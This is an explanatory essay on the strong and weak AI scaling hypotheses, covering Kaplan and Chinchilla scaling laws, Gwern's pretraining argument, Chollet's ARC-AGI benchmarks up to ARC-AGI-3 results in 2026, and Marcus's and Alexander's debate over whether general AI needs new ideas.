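# The strong and weak scaling hypotheses, and the objection that general AI needs new ideas

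## The two hypotheses and the argument that scale is enough

The scaling hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence becomes more capable mainly through size, as bigger networks given more data and computing power pick up abilities that earlier researchers expected to design by hand. The idea goes back to the pioneers of neural networks, but it became an active dispute in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, then by far the largest language model of its kind. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) separated a strong version from a weak one. The strong version is that training ever larger networks on more data is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, once researchers have a design that keeps improving as it grows. The weak version is that scale is important, but AGI also needs algorithms that nobody has found yet.

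A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the network's outputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Large language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which the network goes through a huge body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and large when p is close to 0. Loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base two, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, model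 size or amount of data.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such formulas to transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and one with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. The choice of design did matter, since LSTMs, an older type of network, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

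GPT-3 tested whether loss would keep following the power law as models grew. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the design of GPT-2 almost unchanged, raised the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 175 billion and trained on 300 billion tokens. Loss stayed close to the power law for another hundredfold increase in compute. Unexpectedly, the model could take on tasks without being retrained for them. The researchers gave it a text containing an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples, and it continued with the next case. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, this gave 86.4% accuracy against a previous record of 68%. Critics had recently used the same test, where doubling model size had added 1.5 points, to argue that expanding hardware and data was the wrong path. The example format that raised GPT-3's score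 by 10% lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading comprehension and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even so, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text.

### What each hypothesis claims

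As Gwern words it, the strong hypothesis is that once "we find a scalable architecture", researchers can "simply train ever larger NNs and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". His examples of such architectures are self-attention (the mechanism inside transformers) and convolutions (long the standard for images). He argues that sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. He compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

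The strong hypothesis therefore still leaves a role for ideas, such as the invention of the transformer. The two sides disagree about whether we already have the ideas that AGI needs. This is hard to judge because Gwern does not say how much the recipe has to change before the change counts as a new idea, and a defender can always blame a failure on an architecture that turned out not to be scalable. Gwern also does not insist on a particular architecture. He thinks older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that transformers mostly made training cheaper.

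The weak hypothesis is what he called the view he believed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, held. In his account, DeepMind expected to rebuild a mammalian brain module by module. Each module would be enormous and could scale on its own, but people would first have to "find the right algorithms" for it, using compute to help them search. He guessed this would take another decade or two if all went well.

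The strong view draws on an older observation about the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while, and then a more general method that could use more computation overtook theirs. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. Sutton's conclusion is weaker than the strong scaling hypothesis, though. He advises researchers to work on general methods of search and learning instead of building in their own discoveries, and someone who thinks the field still lacks one or two such methods can accept all of that advice.

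*The Scaling Hypothesis* offers little reply to the best-known critics. It mentions the AI researcher François Chollet only as the author of the ARC puzzles, which Gwern suggests as a model for better tests. It cites Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, for a slide that likens intelligence to a cake. Gwern mocks the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in one footnote about excuses for a test of common sense. Gwern attacks critics at length, but mostly for their failed predictions and authoritative tone.

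### The pretraining argument

Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence by following a single training run, measured in bits per character, with numbers he offers only as illustration. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. It learns letter frequencies almost at once, which lowers the figure to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words (after "Jefferson", "Washington" becomes more likely) lowers it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. From there, each further tenth of a bit is harder to gain than the one before, because the remaining mistakes are rare. Matching "he" and "she" to the right person saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone died ten sentences ago saves far less.

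Humans manage about 0.7 bits, on the estimates he uses. The gap between the model and humans must then come from cases that word statistics do not cover, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer freezes rather than melts, or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests is up to. A model that does not understand such things will have a higher loss, so a model with a low enough loss must understand them. If it predicted every text as well as a person could, it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text, which is about as close as he comes to a working test for AGI.

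An obvious worry is that the network will memorise examples instead. Gwern replies that memorising is the better strategy only early on. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, but it can't store every sum on the internet. As examples accumulate, a table of memorised sums has to grow while the procedure stays the same size, so at some point addition becomes the simplest way to predict the sums.

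He did not find the argument convincing on its own, and said it felt too much like a magic trick. Under "reasons for doubt" he listed several ways the argument could be true in theory but useless in practice. It might take more text than exists. The networks might have to be 100 orders of magnitude larger. They might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. Or abstraction might need "an entirely different architecture", in which case current models would level off at poor performance whatever anyone did.

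GPT-3 settled the question for him: "But apparently, it would've worked fine." That is a lot to conclude from one model, and GPT-3 is better evidence against some doubts than others. It showed that useful and unplanned abilities appear at a scale people can afford. It could not rule out that the curve will level off later, somewhere short of abstraction, which is more or less the weak hypothesis.

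### How far the curve goes

Gwern takes the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to their models, with $C$ the training compute in petaflop/s-days:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives 1.24. Because the exponent is tiny, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 10%, and halving it takes $2^{1/0.048}$, or about 1.9 million, times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that this is easy to miss in the published graphs because both axes are logarithmic. Gwern himself made an extrapolation that he called irresponsible. He guessed that humans have about half of GPT-3's loss and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020.

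Gwern also writes that GPT-3 "halved" the loss of GPT-2, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed units. The 3.3 is in bits, since it is the base-two logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10 (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between). The 1.73 is in nats, since the GPT-3 curve continues the one from Kaplan and colleagues, who use nats. A perplexity of 10 is 2.30 nats, which is also what their formula for model size gives for a network of 1.5 billion parameters. So the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or about a quarter. If anything, this helps the strong hypothesis, because the jump in ability that impressed people came from a smaller improvement in loss than Gwern thought. The next thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 28%, slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

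The larger trouble with the formula is that it runs all the way down to zero. No reader can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that their lines must flatten somewhere, though they saw no sign of it yet. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the law. They trained over 400 models and found that the field had been making its networks too big for the amount of text it fed them. On Kaplan's fit, tenfold compute should buy a network about five times larger and only twice the data. On theirs, size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To check, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tests. Their law, with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens,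 is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is what remains with an infinite network and infinite data, an estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself. For GPT-3 the law gives 2.00. Of the 0.31 above the floor, only 0.06 comes from limited size and 0.25 comes from too little text. Here is how the two formulas extrapolate, if size and data grow by equal factors from GPT-3's:

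| Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.80 |
| 1.9 million | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.69 |

The two research groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, so only the shapes of the columns are comparable. The constants are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, disputes the estimates and their confidence intervals, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats all such laws as local empirical fits rather than universal ones.

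With the floor included, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10% instead of 28%. Progress still continues, because even a perfect reader could not get below the floor, and the part above it, which a model can still learn, shrinks by nearly two thirds, from 0.31 to 0.11. But if Gwern is right that the last bits are the deepest, then most of what matters for AGI lies within a very narrow range of loss, and it becomes important to know where in that range the abilities are.

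### From low loss to general ability

*larger language models may disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps. The first three are that loss will keep falling with more compute and data; that it could well fall to the limit set by the true unpredictability of text; and that a model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. The blogger accepts these but rejects the fourth, that the falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take one order of magnitude more compute or a hundred orders of magnitude, and the first three steps would be equally true either way.

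The only evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted even that. On most tasks GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. It was also unclear what the examples did, since a hundred sentence pairs are too few to teach French. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, looked at GPT-3's poor scores for translating without examples and found that it had often not attempted a translation. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples showed it that translation was the task. The 2020 results were therefore a poor measure of how much scale had added. But nostalgebraist admits that none of this shows GPT-3 was no smarter than its predecessors, since prompting also hides abilities that a model has.

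Janus replied in the comments that a gain can barely change the average loss and still turn a useless system into a useful one. If a task takes 100 steps and one fatal error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and fix them, and nostalgebraist, who had not considered the argument before, answered that it only matters when the success rates happen to lie in the right range. Still, Janus's argument is the best reason to expect the fourth step to hold for long tasks. In the post, nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That has not held up, although models have changed in more than size since then.

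*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the human benchmark by pointing out that in direct comparisons even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word. A rough conversion of Gwern's own figures also puts GPT-3 past the benchmark. The data set of Kaplan and colleagues held 96 gigabytes of text in 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 characters per token. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or about 0.6 bits per character, which is below the 0.7 that was supposed to mark human understanding. The comparison is loose because the people were not guessing words from web pages. But GPT-3 plainly did not understand everything a person does, so the pretraining argument no longer has a definite target. A low enough loss may still require understanding, but nobody can say how low it would have to be.

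The same post offers a reductio in which a program stores all its training text in a table and looks up what usually comes next. With enough text, it too would reach any loss you like, but no one thinks it's a path to AGI. The argument therefore needs the premise that the required loss can be reached with a practical amount of data and compute, which is nostalgebraist's fourth step. The post also compares scaling to climbing to the moon by ladder, where every metre does bring you closer. These examples show that the inference is invalid as it stands, but not that scaling neural networks is like climbing a ladder to the moon.

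The post then turns to more direct objections. One, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one. This suggests that thought has parts that recombine like the words of a sentence, and ordinary training may not produce such a structure in a network. Another is that GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, which suggests that it relied more on memorised cases than on search. A third is that a trained model cannot commit new facts to long-term memory without the risk of overwriting old ones. A commenter objected that most of this would equally rule out human brains, which are also made of neurons and also forget. The reply was that brains do not get their wiring from the training method that networks use. That seems fair, but the objection then depends on what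 this kind of training produces, which only experiments can show. The post's author did not think that any of the ten arguments strongly refuted the scaling view.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, also doubt that experiments can answer the question. They define the hypotheses differently: the weak one is that loss falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Neither is about missing algorithms, so a believer in Gwern's weak hypothesis could accept both. They argue that the weak claim is easy to falsify but uninteresting by itself, because nobody would care about loss if it had no link to ability. They consider the strong claim interesting but unfalsifiable, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Any new ability counts as confirmation, and any missing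 ability can be expected from a bigger model. They add that the apparent jumps in ability may come from how tests are scored. In one study they cite, GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the test counted only fully correct answers, but gradually when it measured how far off each answer was.

The charge fits a good deal of what Gwern wrote. In a dialogue he imagined, he is asked what a larger model would be able to do and answers "I don't know", and he knows of no one who does. In one place he was more specific. Based on the graphs, he expected many benchmarks, such as the common-sense test WinoGrande, to be beaten by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. Because he gave a test and a model size, the forecast could have turned out wrong. In December 2020 he noted that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters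 could or still could not do.

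## Chollet's objection and the ARC tests

In the pretraining argument, ability at many tasks counts as a sign of intelligence. Chollet (2019) rejected this inference in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, six months before GPT-3. He argued that developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence.

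He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes into account what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet did not claim this was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it.

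Chess shows why Chollet thought the distinction mattered. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine, because its builders may have found a shortcut that works only for chess. He gives the same answer to people who complain that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it.

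Data can provide a shortcut too. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it could master any video game. But its ability to handle situations unlike its examples depends on how it measures similarity, and more data does not change that. He thought the deep networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found strategies that reliably beat it.

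If this is right, more pretraining makes a model better at everything that resembles its training text, and no better at anything else. Gwern's point about addition counters this directly, since it implies that more data can change how far a network generalises. Chollet allowed that some descendant of deep learning might generalise more strongly. He said high skill could never show this, and that researchers needed a test that controlled for knowledge and practice.

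### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The test he published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has irregular green lines on a black background. The second is identical except that every area completely enclosed by green is yellow. To solve it, you need to know the difference between inside and outside, and to notice that a loop with a gap doesn't enclose an area.

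Chollet restricted the puzzles to concepts that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people are born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He excluded words and cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other puzzles should not help.

On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Even the far larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, against more than 95% for people, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. This is the best evidence for Chollet's objection, since growth in pretraining over the same years had transformed scores on almost every other test. But programs could solve some ARC-AGI-1 tasks through shortcuts. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by brute force, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

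In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times the compute it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. OpenAI had specialised this version for the test. Like its predecessors, o3 was a large language model, but it used test-time reasoning, working through many intermediate steps before answering. Chollet accepted the result as a real change. He attributed it to "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to each problem while working on it, and took it as confirmation that pretraining alone had not been enough.

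He has a good case on that narrow point. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and their competitions. Whether the result counts against the strong scaling hypothesis depends on whether test-time reasoning is itself a form of scale.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so a typical one took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 no more than 2%, but about a year later frontier models had come close to the maximum score. Much smaller systems have also improved in the foundation's competition, where the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch,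 scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model is about 1/2,300 the size of GPT-3, which scored 0% on the earlier, easier test. Solving these puzzles evidently doesn't require a large model, although a small model built for one kind of puzzle may have only the task-specific skill that Chollet warned about.

He and his colleagues suspect that the big laboratories also got their scores by training on similar puzzles. A laboratory can have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, little in the private test is new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the authors believe this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes,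 and the prompt contained neither the codes nor the name of the test.

This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that Google had it practise on millions of artificial puzzles. The original puzzles had been public since 2019, and the model could have learned the colours from those. The charge also creates a problem for Chollet, because if critics can attribute any high score to practice, his objection becomes as hard to refute as the claim that a bigger model will fix any failure. He addressed this by building a test that should be harder to practise for.

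### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. In a game code-named tu93, the player has to discover that the coloured shapes form a maze with standing guards and moving patrols. The foundation tests frontier models on 55 private games, which it deliberately made different from the 25 public ones.

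The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, then, up to a cap for very fast play, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

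The baseline comes from 486 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Only ten people tried each game, so the baseline is less reliable than it would be if all 486 had played every game. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten completed each one. The baseline for a level is the median among only those who finished it, which makes it harder to beat than a typical player would be.

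At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled its makers because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the test setup. The foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history to fit in the model's working memory. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which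 no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The foundation adopted a similar setup, the Provider Adapter, alongside its standard one. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra on both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (here to the nearest hundred dollars) for the private games, by how much reasoning the testers asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
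|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved. The setting made a large difference when the reasoning was not preserved, presumably because the model had to work out again whatever it had not written down. In both setups, the most careful play also cost the least.

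The claim in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is about half right. The adapter accounts for the step from 62.7% to 99.9%, but Astra's score in the standard harness was already eight times Sol's. When OpenAI made much the same change for Sol, its scores only tripled and were still far below Astra's. The kind of help a harness gives also matters. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapter contains no advice about games. A person playing tu93 also remembers what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

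Newer models have changed the scores again. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, in results that the foundation released on December 4, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. People still cost far less. The run cost about $315 per game across 55 games, while human players were paid about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

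In its notes on s5i5, a game where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured parts, Astra invented a shorthand for the state of the board and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for the game tu93, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

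This looks a lot like the approach Chollet had advocated, in which a neural network suggests promising building blocks and a symbolic search assembles them into a new program for each problem. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, called the notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But the notes do not show whether OpenAI built in anything like Chollet's search or the model learned to work this way in training.

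### The experience that the score leaves out

After Astra, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his expected date for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). As recently as December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had written that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

A month after Astra, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted a harsher remark of his, that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into large language models. Chollet said this in 2024, before o3, so it is not his verdict on Astra. The claim has held up poorly, because the systems that later beat his tests were built on large language models, and the first of them came from OpenAI.

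His definition has held up better than his forecasts, because ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of it. The score counts only the experience a model gains inside a game, not anything from before the game began. In the 2019 paper, Chollet treats the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as a skill it produced. On that reading, all of a model's training data counts as experience, and the efficiency is very poor. GPT-3 alone trained on 300 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need roughly 2,600 years to read that much.

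You could instead treat the trained model as the system and its training as prior knowledge, much as evolution gave people theirs. Chollet anticipated this comparison and argued that evolution can pass very little information through the genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time, so what people are born with is small and mostly shared with other animals. He also wrote that nobody should use a test like his on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. By that rule, nobody should ever have tested a large language model on ARC, and a high score would prove as little as a low one. The rule is hard to apply now because people cited low scores as evidence against scaling for years.

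For the scaling debate, though, whether Astra's training gave it a general ability to learn matters more than whether it learned efficiently over its whole history. Chollet originally claimed that more data can raise skill without extending generalisation at all. If the private games are as new as their designers intended, Astra's training produced the generalisation that he said money and data could not be relied on to produce. Someone who holds the strong scaling hypothesis can accept that the training was very inefficient, because the hypothesis requires only that it be affordable.

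OpenAI may still have achieved Astra's score by training it on large numbers of similar games. The public games had been available for months, and *ARC-AGI-3* had warned about this kind of preparation. Either targeted practice or a real advance could explain a jump from below 1% to 62.7% in about five months. But the designers rejected games that resembled existing ones and kept the private set unlike the public one, which makes it less likely that practice explains the whole jump. ARC Prize describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

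The foundation does not describe success at the games as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, so success at them does not show how well a model would handle messier problems. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

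## Marcus's and LeCun's objections that a component is missing

Gary Marcus thinks today's networks lack rules that operate on symbols, and Yann LeCun thinks they lack a model of the physical world, learned from something richer than text. If either is right, the strong scaling hypothesis is false unless large networks can learn the missing component in training.

### Rules and variables

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the space of their training examples but have trouble beyond it. He repeats this claim in *Breaking news* (2024).

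A rule that copies its input shows what he means. Suppose a small network with one input and one output for each digit is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, all of them even. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the last input never sends a signal. Training changes a connection in proportion to the signal that comes through it, so the connections from that input never change. The last output learns to give 0 every time. Given 1111, the network will probably answer 1110. Most people who saw 0110 copied as 0110 and 1000 as 1000 would get 1111 right, because they would have learned the rule "whatever x is, answer x", which contains a variable.

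In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls such explicit variables and operations over them indispensable. He thinks networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic programs do the reverse, so he wants systems that combine the two (neurosymbolic AI). He had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI.

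The copying example depends on the network's design, though. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place carries over to others. Marcus could reply that sharing the weights builds in part of the rule. But weight sharing is already in use, and the strong hypothesis allows for ideas that researchers already have.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

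In 2022 Marcus argued with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, about whether size alone would fix such problems. Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. For his post *My Bet*, Alexander gave nine of them to an improved version of GPT-3, along with similar prompts of his own in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. When a prompt put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 had given the total as 24, and GPT-3 gave it as 4. GPT-3 also answered correctly that someone from Mykonos would speak Greek and that drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid would kill you. It still gave the wrong location for keys left in a pub. Alexander scored it at five to seven out of nine, depending on how strictly he graded. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six.

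Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right about a missing component, but argued that none of these failures could be evidence for it if the next model corrected them.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change", because he and his co-author Ernest Davis could still break them easily. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had just become a popular way to improve GPT-3's reasoning. Davis added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 reasoned that it would take nine months.

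Davis also objected that Alexander had rerun only the prompts that the older model failed, so he could not see whether the newer one had got worse at anything. A model that gets each answer right 60% of the time by luck will fix about 60% of its failures on a second try without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers that had got worse. This weakens Alexander's second comparison more than his first, since Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

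Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find many. He asked instead why Marcus thought models would stop improving before they reached human level. He had given a five-year-old the questions used to test GPT-3. She got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would say that she lacked a component that adults have. Alexander suggested that modelling the world may be the deepest layer of pattern-matching, and that networks develop it as they grow, without anyone building it in. He was "close to 50-50" on this.

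Alexander gave a 90% chance that the first AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without people deliberately adding the neurosymbolic systems Marcus wanted. He therefore thought Marcus was too confident. But he gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift, which is roughly the strong scaling hypothesis, so he thought that hypothesis was more likely to be false than true. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him.

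Marcus and Alexander gave each other little to test, because Marcus did not name a kind of question that no larger network would ever answer, and Alexander did not say how large a network would have to be.

### Exponential data

Marcus found more quantitative support in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a study of multimodal models, which learn from images and text together. The researchers found that a model's performance on a concept rises in a straight line only if the number of training examples of that concept rises exponentially:

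$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If ten times as many pictures of a rare bird add 10 points of accuracy, gaining another 10 points takes a hundred times the original number of pictures. Marcus concluded that the demand for data must eventually exceed the supply, and that scaling "will never get us to AGI".

Believers in scaling already knew that equal gains require ever larger multiples of data, because their own curves show it. The study's new finding is that the most extra data is needed for whatever is rare in the training set. But a test of recognising things is largely a test of knowing facts, and nobody can work out from a rule what an unfamiliar bird looks like. Addition, Gwern's example, is different because there is a procedure to learn. The study is therefore better evidence that models will stay weak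 on obscure facts than that they can't learn rules.

### Symbols that nobody built in

Marcus welcomed the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra invented for the ARC-AGI-3 games as a vindication, but it is awkward for both sides. He has long held that general intelligence needs symbols, and that people have to add them because training alone will not produce them. The shorthand supports the first claim, but if it came out of training, it counts against the second and supports Alexander's 2022 guess. A language model is trained on a great deal of algebra and program code, so it could have learned symbolic notation without anyone building it in.

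Outsiders know little about how Astra works, as Marcus complained in September 2026. He called the robustness of its symbolic models "THE key question" and expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

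Marcus has a better argument when he turns to products. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming agent, Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. These are fixed IF-THEN rules, in the style of classical AI. He wrote that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

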